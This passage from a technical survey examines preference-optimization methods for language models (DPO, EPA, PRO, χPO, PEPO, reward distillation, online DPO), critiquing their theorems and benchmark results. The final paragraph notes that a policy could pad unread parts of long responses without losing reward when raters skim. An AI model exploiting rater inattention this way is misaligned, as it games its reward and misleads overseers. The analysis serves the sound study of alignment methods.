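Nobody could compute the sum over all responses, even with the right samples, so Hong and colleagues adapt energy discrepancy, a method Schröder and others published in 2023. It randomly alters each preferred response and contrasts the original with other responses that could have produced the same altered version. Hong and colleagues prove in Theorem 3.2 that the true rewards uniquely minimize the resulting loss whenever the altered version leaves some uncertainty about the original.

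This condition is too weak as stated. Suppose there are four responses, and the alteration replaces A or B with a random choice between A and B, and C or D with a random choice between C and D. The altered version always leaves uncertainty about the original, but the method never contrasts A or B with C or D. Adding 1 to the rewards of both A and B leaves the energy discrepancy unchanged, so the minimizer is not unique. The alterations have to link all the responses, either directly or through chains of other responses. The Bradley-Terry model has the same requirement with unlimited data.

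By Theorem 3.3, a contrast with M sampled negatives for each of N preferred responses approaches the energy discrepancy as M and N grow, if the alteration is as likely to turn one response into another as to turn it back. Hong and colleagues don't show that their negatives meet this condition. They follow a rule of thumb that negatives should be informative about the preferred response and highly varied.

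The resulting loss, Energy Preference Alignment (EPA), uses two kinds of negatives. Strong negatives are the losers for the same prompt, which resemble the winner. Weak negatives are responses to other prompts in the same training batch, such as a sonnet or a piece of code, treated as answers to the bread question. They cost nothing to collect. For one winner, the loss is

−log { exp r̂(w) / [exp r̂(w) + Σ exp r̂(strong) + Σ exp r̂(weak)] },

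where the policy calculates every implicit reward for the winner's own prompt. With one strong negative and no weak ones, this is the DPO loss.

In the earlier example with a winner w, a loser l and an unseen response u, the policies P, Q and R all had a DPO loss of 0.489, although Q gave the winner a probability of only 0.01. If u is a weak negative, the EPA loss is 0.978 for P, 1.202 for Q and 0.886 for R, compared with 1.099 for the reference. Q's loss is higher than the reference's, so training that starts from the reference and lowers this loss at every step can't reach Q. If u is not among the negatives, the three policies still have equal losses.

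Most of the responses that matter to a developer belong to that second case. Response C would become a weak negative only if it appeared in the batch as a response to another prompt. Otherwise the EPA loss doesn't contain its reward, and the argument behind Proposition B.5 applies to EPA too. When the rewards are free parameters fitted to a finite dataset, the loss also keeps falling as the rewards of all the negatives go to minus infinity. So EPA has both of the failures that the Infinite Preference Model was meant to remove.

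Weak negatives also say little about quality. With unlimited data, free rewards and only weak negatives, the best fit is

r̂(x, y) = log [p_w(y | x) / m(y)] + a constant for each prompt,

where p_w is the distribution of winners for the prompt and m is the distribution of responses to other prompts. This reward measures how much more typical a response is of this prompt than of the rest of the dataset. Advice about rising dough and advice about doubling the yeast would both score well.

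Weak negatives, such as a sonnet given in answer to a question about bread, affect training mostly indirectly, through the model's shared weights. The reference policy already makes the sonnet extremely unlikely, so lowering its probability further hardly changes what the policy produces. However, its implicit reward starts at 0, like that of every other response, so it initially affects the shared weights as strongly as a response that lost a real comparison. With one strong and two weak negatives, two thirds of the initial contrast comes from the weak ones. Hong and colleagues interpret weak negatives as a regularizer added to DPO.

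### Results on Mistral-7B

Hong and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on UltraFeedback, which has four responses per prompt, labeled by GPT-4. One version of the data keeps only the best response and one other for each prompt. They evaluated the trained models on AlpacaEval 2.0, in which GPT-4-turbo compares a model's responses to 805 prompts with its own. The length-controlled win rate corrects for the judge's preference for long answers. They also used MT-Bench, in which GPT-4 scores single-turn and multi-turn conversations from 1 to 10.

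| Method | Responses per prompt | Weak negatives | Win rate | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | – | – | 8.16% | 6.44 |
| Weak negatives only | winner | 2 | 9.37% | 6.57 |
| DPO | 2 | 0 | 17.43% | 7.55 |
| EPA | 2 | 2 | 19.20% | 7.71 |
| DPO on rankings (Plackett-Luce) | 4 | 0 | 15.95% | 7.57 |
| NCA | 4 | 0 | 15.08% | 7.28 |
| infoNCA | 4 | 0 | 17.30% | 7.50 |
| EPA | 4 | 2 | 22.03% | 7.58 |

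H. Chen and others proposed the NCA and infoNCA losses in 2024. NCA classifies each labelled response separately, so it isn't limited to differences between responses. Hong and colleagues treat infoNCA as EPA without weak negatives, since it contrasts the winner only with its three losers. Adding two weak negatives to infoNCA raised the win rate by 4.7 percentage points. Weak negatives alone had almost no effect, as one would expect if they teach the model relevance and not quality.

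The improvement over DPO with pairs is only 1.8 points. If each of the 805 verdicts counts as either a win or a loss, sampling error alone gives each win rate a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. Most of the training runs also used a single random seed. The 6.1-point lead over DPO on rankings is much harder to attribute to chance.

For each method, the researchers kept whichever of three checkpoints, one per epoch, had the best MT-Bench score, so every method's MT-Bench score in the table is a little too high. EPA also had an extra setting to tune, the number of weak negatives, and its results depend on it. With pairs, one weak negative gave a win rate of 21.14%, but six gave 16.63%, which is below DPO's. With four responses, eight weak negatives gave the highest win rate, 24.54%, but also the lowest MT-Bench score of any EPA version, 7.19. The versions in the table were not those with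 the highest win rates, so the table does not exaggerate EPA's best result on AlpacaEval. But the best number of weak negatives differs between the two benchmarks, even though their judges are closely related.

Hong and colleagues also trained DPO on the weak negatives, using them as the losing responses in additional pairs. DPO's win rate rose to 18.99% with one extra pair per prompt and 18.49% with two. EPA with the same numbers of weak negatives scored 21.14% and 19.20%. Around half of EPA's gain over DPO therefore comes from the extra comparisons, which the Bradley-Terry model can also use.

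On pairs, adding a constant margin to the loser's reward worked better than adding weak negatives, raising DPO's win rate to 22.33%. EPA with a margin reached 23.00%, only 0.7 points higher. The runs with margins used the best β from earlier work instead of 0.01, so they aren't strictly comparable with the table. A margin of 1.4 has the same effect on the loss as about four copies of the loser, so the winner has to lead by more, but every unseen response remains as arbitrary as before. Benchmark gains of this size are therefore poor evidence that a method has solved the uniqueness problem.

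A more direct test is to check whether the implicit rewards follow the true ones. For 500 held-out prompts with four scored responses each, the average correlation between implicit reward and score was 0.47 for DPO and 0.58 for EPA with pairs. This is an improvement, but 0.58 is still far from the exact linear relationship that Theorem 3.1 requires. The test also covers only the same kind of responses as the training data.

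In other experiments, the researchers varied β from 0.01 to 0.5 and compared the MT-Bench score with the KL divergence from the reference model. EPA scored higher than DPO at large divergences, but the two were indistinguishable at small ones. EPA's score peaked at the end of the second epoch, while DPO's fell quickly after the first. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, DPO raised the model's accuracy from 42.1% to 46.3%, while with EPA it was 41.9%.

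EPA also uses more memory and computation, which Hong and colleagues call a major handicap. The policy must process every negative together with the winner's prompt. With one strong and two weak negatives, it processes four responses per winner, compared with two for DPO. With three strong and eight weak negatives, it processes twelve.

In their 2024 abstract, Hong and colleagues say that EPA's approximation error almost surely vanishes with enough negatives. In the version for the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning, they leave this claim out of the abstract and present EPA as a loss adapted from earlier work to show their model's practical use. The later description is fairer because the negatives are far from meeting the theorem's conditions.

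### Restoring a missing part of the DPO loss

Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, keep the Bradley-Terry model and bring in the unseen responses through a regularizer. They start by splitting the DPO loss into two parts. If g is the winner's implicit reward minus the loser's, then

−log σ(g) = −g/2 − ½ log[4σ(g)σ(−g)] + log 2.

The term −g/2 decreases at a constant rate as the gap g grows. The next term is zero when g = 0 and grows as g moves away from zero in either direction. It has the same value whichever response won, so a developer can calculate it for any two responses, including ones that no rater has compared. Ordinary DPO calculates it only for the labelled pairs, which is why the loss stays the same when the probabilities of both responses fall by the same factor.

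The regularizer can instead cover pairs drawn from a distribution μ that gives every response a positive probability. Guo and colleagues prove that at the optimum, if there is one, the ratio of the policy's probability to the reference's is then the same for all unseen responses. The ratio is higher for responses that did better than average in the comparisons and lower for those that did worse. So the policy keeps the reference's relative probabilities among unseen responses, as it did with a ridge penalty on the rewards.

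PRO can't compute a regularizer over all responses, so it combines the unseen ones into a single "hyper response". Its probability is 1 minus the total probability of the labelled responses, which DPO already calculates. PRO gives the labelled responses the same optimal probabilities as the full regularizer would.

On the bread prompt, A beat B and the hyper response consists only of C. Let β be 1, the regularizer's weight α be 2, and μ assign each of the three responses a probability of 1/3. If a response counts as tied with itself, A's implicit reward at the optimum is 0.89 above C's, and B's is 0.89 below C's. With the usual reference probabilities, the policy gives A a probability of 0.25, B 0.13 and C 0.62. The estimate is now finite even with a single unanimous comparison, and C's probability is determined.

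The finite estimate depends on α. In this example no optimum exists unless α is above 1.125, because a weaker regularizer can't balance the constant pull of −g/2. The choice of μ matters just as much. If μ were the reference policy and the labelled responses were long, with probabilities around 10^(−60), α would have to be extremely large, so a developer has to choose a μ that gives the labelled responses a substantial share of its probability.

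Combining the unseen responses also makes the loss depend only on their total probability. If the bread prompt had a thousand unseen responses instead of one, PRO would fix their total at 0.62 but not how the policy divides it among them. Guo and colleagues accept this because, they argue, most unseen responses start with such low probabilities that moderate increases do little harm.

For long responses, even the total probability provides little information, because it is close to 1 under both the policy and the reference. The implicit reward of the hyper response is then almost exactly 0 throughout training. In practice, PRO would therefore compare the winner and the loser with a fixed zero point, which stops them from both becoming less likely. This protects against the drift seen in DPO, but it gives no information about which unseen responses are good.

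PRO can also learn from ratings of single responses, since the first part of the loss needs only a score for each response. Guo and colleagues report that PRO performed about as well with 100 undesirable responses for every desirable one as it did with balanced data.

### Energy-Based Reward Models

The method in *Energy-Based Reward Models for Robust Language Model Alignment* (Lochab and Zhang, 2025) has a similar name but addresses a different problem. It models how uncertain the reward of one response is. Its probabilities add up to one over the possible scores for that response, whereas those of the Infinite Preference Model add up to one over all responses.

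The method adds a small network to a trained Bradley-Terry reward model and leaves the reward model's weights unchanged. The network is less than 3% of the reward model's size and learns which scores are plausible for a given hidden state. Lochab and Zhang train it on the reward model's own scores, after removing the roughly 25% of pairs in which the reward model scored the rejected response higher. To score a new response, the method adjusts the original score step by step towards the most plausible value. If the original score is outside the range from −2 to 2, the adjustment starts from a random point in that range instead.

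On a public benchmark of reward models, this correction raised the average score from 42.7 to 46.0, with the largest improvement on pairs that test harmlessness. It may well correct some extreme scores for unfamiliar responses. But it learns from the reward model's existing scores, so it adds no evidence about responses that raters never compared.

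## Pessimism about unseen responses, and collecting the missing comparisons

If the comparisons don't determine C's reward, a developer can train a policy that does reasonably well whatever that reward is, or can ask raters to compare C with other responses. The first approach is called pessimism, a term from offline reinforcement learning (training on a fixed dataset). The developer scores each policy by its worst result under any reward function that fits the data, then looks for the policy with the highest score.

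### Two rewards that fit equally well

Suppose unlimited comparisons have established that A's reward is 1 higher than B's, but nobody has compared C with either. One reward function gives A, B and C rewards of 1, 0 and 2, and another gives them 1, 0 and −2. Both fit the data perfectly. With β = 1 and the usual reference probabilities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, the optimal policy answers with C 89% of the time under the first reward function and 12% of the time under the second.

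To find the less favourable candidate for a given policy, the developer measures how much more the policy earns than a baseline policy under each candidate. Comparing the policy's rewards directly wouldn't work, because rewards have no fixed zero point. Adding 100 to every reward in the first candidate would always make the second look worse. Subtracting the baseline's reward cancels any such constant.

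Depending on the baseline, pessimism can mean leaving the probability of unseen responses unchanged or reducing it. If the baseline is the reference policy, raising C's probability above 0.6 loses reward under the second candidate, and lowering it loses reward under the first. The pessimistic policy leaves C at 0.60 and only shifts probability from B to A, which end at 0.21 and 0.19. If the baseline answers only with A or B, the second candidate is the less favourable one for every policy that ever uses C, and the pessimistic policy cuts C's probability to 0.12.

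### Pessimistic maximum likelihood

In their 2023 paper on pairwise and K-wise comparisons, Zhu and colleagues apply this idea to rewards that are a weighted sum of fixed features. Let Σ be the average of d dᵀ over the training pairs, where d is the difference between the two responses' features. The maximum-likelihood weights ŵ are accurate in directions where the pairs differ a lot, and may be far off in directions where they hardly differ. The plausible weights therefore form an ellipsoid around ŵ that is long in the poorly tested directions. If v is a response's features minus the baseline's, the response's lowest plausible lead over the baseline is

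ŵ · v − c √(vᵀ Σ⁻¹ v),

where c sets the size of the ellipsoid and shrinks as data accumulate. If the pairs never differ in some direction, Σ has no inverse, and only an assumed limit on the size of the weights keeps the lead finite.

The earlier reward model, trained on pairs of 300-token responses, has a weight of 1.39 on accuracy. If its weight on length could be anything from −0.1 to 0.1 per 100 tokens, a pessimistic estimate uses −0.1. A 5,000-token response then loses 4.7 points of reward relative to a 300-token baseline, and it has to be 3.4 points more accurate to make up for that.

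Zhu and colleagues prove that, if the data cover the optimal policy well enough, always choosing the response with the best pessimistic score falls short of the optimal policy by an amount that shrinks as 1/√n. When the choice is based on the ordinary maximum-likelihood estimate instead, they find cases in which the expected shortfall is at least 0.1 for every n above 1. This can happen when a response wins its only comparison, as in the earlier case. Maximum likelihood ranks that response first, but its pessimistic score includes a large deduction because one comparison is little evidence.

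### Covering one policy or all of them

Most of the difficulty is in the words "well enough". *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) measures coverage by the average of π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x) over the policy's own responses, assuming that the reference policy generated the data. In the bread example, this average is 10 for a policy that always gives A, and 1.1 for the pessimistic policy that left C at 0.60.

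With a pessimistic method, the number of comparisons needed to match a given policy depends only on that policy's coefficient. For methods without pessimism, including ordinary DPO, the known guarantees depend on the largest coefficient among all policies considered. If the reference gives some response a probability of 10^(−60), the policy that always produces it has a coefficient of 10^60, so guarantees that depend on the largest coefficient are useless for language models.

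The coefficient is very sensitive to response length. If the reference stops with probability 1% at each step, an otherwise identical policy that stops with probability 0.6% has a coefficient of 1.8, and its average response is 166 tokens instead of 99. For the earlier policy that stops with probability 0.5%, the coefficient is infinite. Even a pessimistic method is therefore not guaranteed to match that policy, whose responses are about twice as long as the reference's on average.

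### DPO with a supervised loss

*Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (2024) turns pessimism into a loss for training policies directly. An imagined adversary picks the reward function that minimizes the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss plus η times the policy's advantage over a baseline. For a fixed reward r, the best a policy can do under the RLHF objective is β log Z(x). Subtracting the baseline's average reward leaves the baseline's average of

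−β log[π_r(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)].

Since π_ref is fixed, minimizing this is the same as supervised training on the baseline's responses, so the whole objective becomes DPO plus a supervised loss.

The baseline also determines what happens to C here. Suppose A's win over B is the only comparison, β is 1 and the supervised loss has a weight of 1. With the reference policy as the baseline, the optimal probabilities are 0.26 for A, 0.14 for B and exactly 0.60 for C. If each response has its own logit, the derivative of the loss with respect to the logit of any unseen response u is π(u) − π_ref(u), which is zero only when π(u) equals π_ref(u). So this version has a unique, finite optimum after a single unanimous comparison.

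Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, note that the method's developers suggested using the distribution of winners as the baseline. With that baseline, the loss keeps falling as A's probability approaches 1, and the policy ends up repeating the winner.

The guarantee also requires the class of policies to be convex, meaning that any mixture of two policies in the class also belongs to it. Mixing the outputs of two language models does not generally give the output of a third model with the same architecture. Huang and colleagues show that without convexity, the method can fail to compete with well-covered policies.

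### A penalty on the coverage coefficient

Huang and colleagues instead penalize poor coverage itself. Their method, chi-squared preference optimization (χPO), adds a multiple of the χ²-divergence to the KL penalty. Up to scaling, this divergence is the coverage coefficient minus 1. If z is π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x), repeating the DPO derivation with both penalties gives

r(x, y) = β(z + log z) + a constant for each prompt.

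The only change to the DPO loss is therefore to replace log z with z + log z. For large z, the reward must now rise in proportion to z rather than to log z. Suppose nearly all responses have reward 0, one very rare response has reward 2, and β is 0.1. The optimal policy multiplies the rare response's probability by 485 million with the KL penalty alone, but by only about 18 with both penalties.

The new loss also distinguishes the three policies P, Q and R, which fitted a single comparison equally well under DPO. It is 0.405 for R, 0.434 for P and 0.488 for Q, which almost never produced the winner. But log z still has no lower limit, so the loss approaches 0 as the loser's probability approaches 0, whatever the winner's probability. The guarantee assumes the true rewards lie in a fixed range, and training needs a matching limit on the implicit rewards.

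χPO works for general classes of policies, but the guarantee requires that the reference policy produced the training responses. Developers often violate this. UltraFeedback, for example, contains responses from GPT-4 and other proprietary models, and outsiders can't calculate the probabilities that those models gave them.

### Pessimism from disagreement

Barla and colleagues remove this requirement with PEPO (pessimistic ensemble based preference optimization). They split the comparisons into L separate subsets and train one DPO-style policy on each, with a small set of adapter weights per policy. To answer a prompt, the ensemble draws a response from one member and accepts it with a probability that depends on the lowest probability any member assigns to it. If the members disagree, the ensemble usually rejects the response and draws again. A faster version takes the minimum across members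 for each token instead.

PEPO's guarantee requires coverage only of the policy PEPO is compared with, and it doesn't require knowing where the responses came from. But the theorem applies only to finite lists of prompts and responses, and its error bound grows in proportion to the number of responses. For one prompt and all 10^470 strings of 100 tokens, the theorem would also require about 7,600 ensemble members, whereas Barla and colleagues use two or three.

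Disagreement between members is also an imperfect sign that a response is unseen. Suppose one of two members is trained on A beating B, the other on B beating A, and each stops training at a gap of 1. With separate logits and without the small extra margin in PEPO's loss, combining the members lowers the weights of both A and B. Neither member was trained on C, so they agree on it, and its probability rises from 0.60 to 0.71. Real networks may well disagree about C too, because their adapters differ, but this isn't guaranteed.

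| Method | Source of the training responses | Other assumptions behind the guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic maximum likelihood | can be unknown | reward linear in known features |
| DPO with a supervised loss | must cover a known baseline policy | convex class of policies |
| χPO | the reference policy | rewards in a fixed range |
| PEPO | can be unknown | finite lists of prompts and responses |

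PEPO did best of the three DPO-style methods when Barla and colleagues trained on UltraFeedback. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama, PEPO's responses beat the starting model's 76.1% of the time on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 70.7% for χPO and 69.7% for DPO with a supervised loss. For Mistral-7B, the figures were 87.2%, 82.8% and 72.4%. The standard errors are about 1.5 points, but each method's figure comes from its best epoch. Plain DPO improved for a few epochs and then declined, while PEPO's win rate levelled off. PEPO generates responses more slowly because it uses several models, and it doesn't produce a single trained model to pass on to a later stage of training.

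### Distilling a reward model into the policy

Fisch and colleagues bring back the separate reward model, whose scores stay finite and are easier to regularize, but avoid reinforcement learning. They train the policy so that its implicit rewards match the reward model's scores, with the loss

[r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) − (r̂(x, y₁) − r̂(x, y₂))]².

This method, called reward distillation, needs no preference labels because the reward model can score any pair. Fisch and colleagues prove that if the pairs can include any two possible responses, the policy that minimizes this loss is the RLHF optimum for r. If the developer uses only the labelled pairs, C is missing again. If the developer includes C, any error in the reward model's estimate of C's reward carries over to the policy.

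To allow for bad guesses by the reward model, they replace it with an ensemble and choose the policy with the largest worst-case advantage over the reference policy. A small ensemble may contain no good approximation of the true reward, while a very varied one keeps the policy at the reference, because for any change some member will give the new policy a lower reward.

Their Theorem 2 offers a shortcut, which is to take the RLHF-optimal policy for each reward model in the ensemble and pick the one with the smallest forward divergence, KL(π_ref ‖ π). This divergence averages over the reference's responses, so it is large if the policy gives very little probability to a response the reference often produces. The theorem needs an extra condition because its proof swaps a maximum and a minimum, which is valid if the set of rewards contains all mixtures of its members. With only the two candidate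 rewards from the bread example, the shortcut selects the policy that gives C a probability of 0.89, which in the worst case scores 0.83 below the reference policy on the objective. If the set also includes every value of C's reward between −2 and 2, the shortcut gives C the correct probability of 0.60.

In training, Fisch and colleagues use a softer version that adds γ times the forward divergence to the distillation loss of whichever reward model fits the policy best. They also test "pessimistic DPO", which adds the same penalty to the ordinary DPO loss. This is equivalent to the supervised loss with the reference as baseline. The developer can estimate the penalty from samples of the reference policy, without labels.

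Their main experiment was on summarizing Reddit posts. They trained an "oracle" reward model on human preferences, relabelled all the pairs with it and treated its scores as the truth. They then drew training sets of 30,000 pairs, varying the share in which the longer summary won from 20% to 80% in steps of 10 percentage points. In the full relabelled data, the share was 61%. The ensemble had five reward models, trained on subsets in which the longer summary won 20%, 40%, 50%, 60% or 80% of the time.

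Every method improved on the starting policy, whose average oracle reward was about −1. When the longer summary was preferred in at most half the pairs, all the distillation methods beat DPO and IPO (p < 0.01), and the ensemble generally did best. When it was preferred in more than 60%, distillation from a single reward model did best and again beat DPO and IPO (p < 0.01). Pessimistic DPO did not outperform the distillation methods, so the forward divergence alone doesn't explain the gains.

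The ensemble succeeded partly because the researchers knew that length was the problem and built the reward models to differ in the lengths they favoured. During training on data that favoured short summaries, the best-fitting reward model was often one trained to favour long ones. An ensemble made from checkpoints of a single training run brought no improvement. On a helpfulness dataset without an added bias, the gains were small. The ensemble method beat the starting policy 65.8% of the time, compared with 64.2% for DPO. Compared directly with DPO, the ensemble method won 49.7% of the time and lost 46.9%.

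### Comparing the policy's own responses

Pessimism lowers the average reward when an unseen response is good. If C's true reward is 2, the pessimistic policy that left C at 0.60 has an average reward of 1.39, while the optimal policy has 1.83. Finding out whether C is good requires comparing it with other responses.

The usual procedure is to sample responses from the current policy, ask raters to compare them, refit on the enlarged dataset and repeat. Ford's condition requires each new response to have a win and a loss that connect it to the old ones. For example, if the only comparison so far is A beating B, a new response C would complete a cycle by beating A and losing to B. At least some comparisons should therefore pair a new response with an old one, because new responses compared only with each other are disconnected from the old ones in the comparison graph.

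This sampling can't cover every string, but it concentrates on those the current policy is likely to produce. A response that the policy produces 1% of the time has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 300 samples. One that it produces once in a trillion samples will almost certainly be missing, but users will almost certainly never see it. Long responses hardly ever repeat, so sampling helps with them through the reward model's shared weights, which are now trained on text of the kind and length that the policy writes. Refitting changes the policy, which then produces other unseen responses, so one round is rarely enough.

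The procedure corrects overestimates much faster than underestimates. If the fitted reward for C is 2, the policy answers with C 89% of the time and raters soon judge it. If the fitted reward is −4, the policy answers with C 1.9% of the time, and ten samples have only a 17% chance of including it. Barla and colleagues point out that popular online methods have no way to seek out uncertain responses, and suggest using an ensemble optimistically to find them.

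### Which pairs to compare

Comparisons between responses with similar rewards are best for estimating those rewards. They carry the most weight in Bong and Rinaldo's matrix, and they produce a win for each response sooner. It therefore makes sense to compare a new response with an old one that has a similar estimated reward.

When training a policy with DPO, the quality of the winning response matters more. In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) ranked five responses to each UltraFeedback prompt by a reward model's scores, then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on different combinations of them. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, averaged over three runs. The starting model scored 12.7%.

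| Winner | Loser | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| best | high | 33.6% |
| best | medium | 34.2% |
| best | low | 34.5% |
| best | worst | 36.5% |
| high | worst | 30.9% |
| medium | worst | 26.7% |
| low | worst | 25.8% |

Improving the winner from "low" to "best" added 10.7 points, while changing the loser made at most a 2.9-point difference. In another test, Pan and colleagues kept the same winners and chose worse losers to widen the quality gap, which added only 0.8 to 1.4 points.

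They also kept the best responses as winners and sampled the losers from the policy during training. They show that for small β this is nearly the same as supervised training on the winners. Consistent with this, this form of online DPO scored 37.6% and supervised training scored 35.8%. The comparison graph suggests why the new samples add so little. The policy's own responses lose every comparison, so no arrow leads out of them, and the data can never show that one of them is better than the existing winners.

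Redundant pairs can do harm with some losses. If A beats B and B beats C, adding A's win over C should make a developer more confident that A is better than C. Fisch and colleagues show that under IPO it instead shrinks the gap between A and C in the log-ratios, from 10 to 6.7 when τ = 0.1, because IPO aims for the same gap in every pair. In their tests, pessimistic DPO was almost unaffected.

### Online against offline training

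Small amounts of new data can help. In a dataset with good winners, Pan and colleagues replaced 10% of the losers with samples from the starting policy, and the win rate rose from 34.5% to 39.4%. Replacing 20% gave 39.2%. The same change to a dataset with poor winners raised the win rate only from 25.8% to 27.7%. Accuracy on GSM8K improved by about a point with both datasets, but with good winners the score on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, fell from 58.6 to 56.7. Pan and colleagues cite other work that found training unstable with much larger shares of new samples.

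Xu, Fu and colleagues ran repeated rounds of DPO using only the policy's own responses. In their safety experiment, this raised the share of safe responses from 71.8% to 86.7% after one round and 99.9% after three. On a general dialogue dataset, an independent reward model gave average scores of 0.611 to offline DPO, 0.678 to repeated DPO and 0.718 to PPO.

In both experiments, however, a learned reward model labelled the new pairs, and no person judged the new responses. The graph gained links, but their direction came from the reward model's extrapolation. Such labels may be good enough for a property as easy to recognize as safety, but they can't reveal that the reward model is wrong about an unfamiliar response.

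Even correctly labelled new comparisons are not sufficient, because the loss can still fail to use the evidence they supply. For programming problems, Xu, Fu and colleagues labelled the new pairs by running tests. On CodeContests, the repeated version of DPO solved 3.2% of problems, still far below the starting model's 15.2%. PPO improved on the starting model using the same tests.

### The price of a comparison

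Huang and colleagues describe online feedback as costly and impractical in many settings. Suppose a developer has 10,000 prompts, samples four new responses to each, and compares every new response with two old ones. That takes 80,000 comparisons per round, and many new responses will still have only wins or only losses. If a token is about three quarters of a word and raters read 240 words a minute, reading both responses in every comparison takes roughly 2,500 hours for 300-token responses and almost 42,000 hours for 5,000-token responses.

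Raters will skim such texts. Suppose the better of two long responses has a reward 3 higher, but half the raters lose track and pick at random. The better response then wins 73% of the time instead of 95%, and with unlimited data the fitted gap is about 1. Random choices shrink the gap but preserve the order. If tired raters instead prefer whichever response looks more thorough, the fitted gap can have the wrong sign, and collecting more comparisons won't correct it. If they read just the first 1,000 tokens, two responses that differ only after that point are equally likely to win, so a policy can fill the other 4,000 tokens with anything without lowering its reward.
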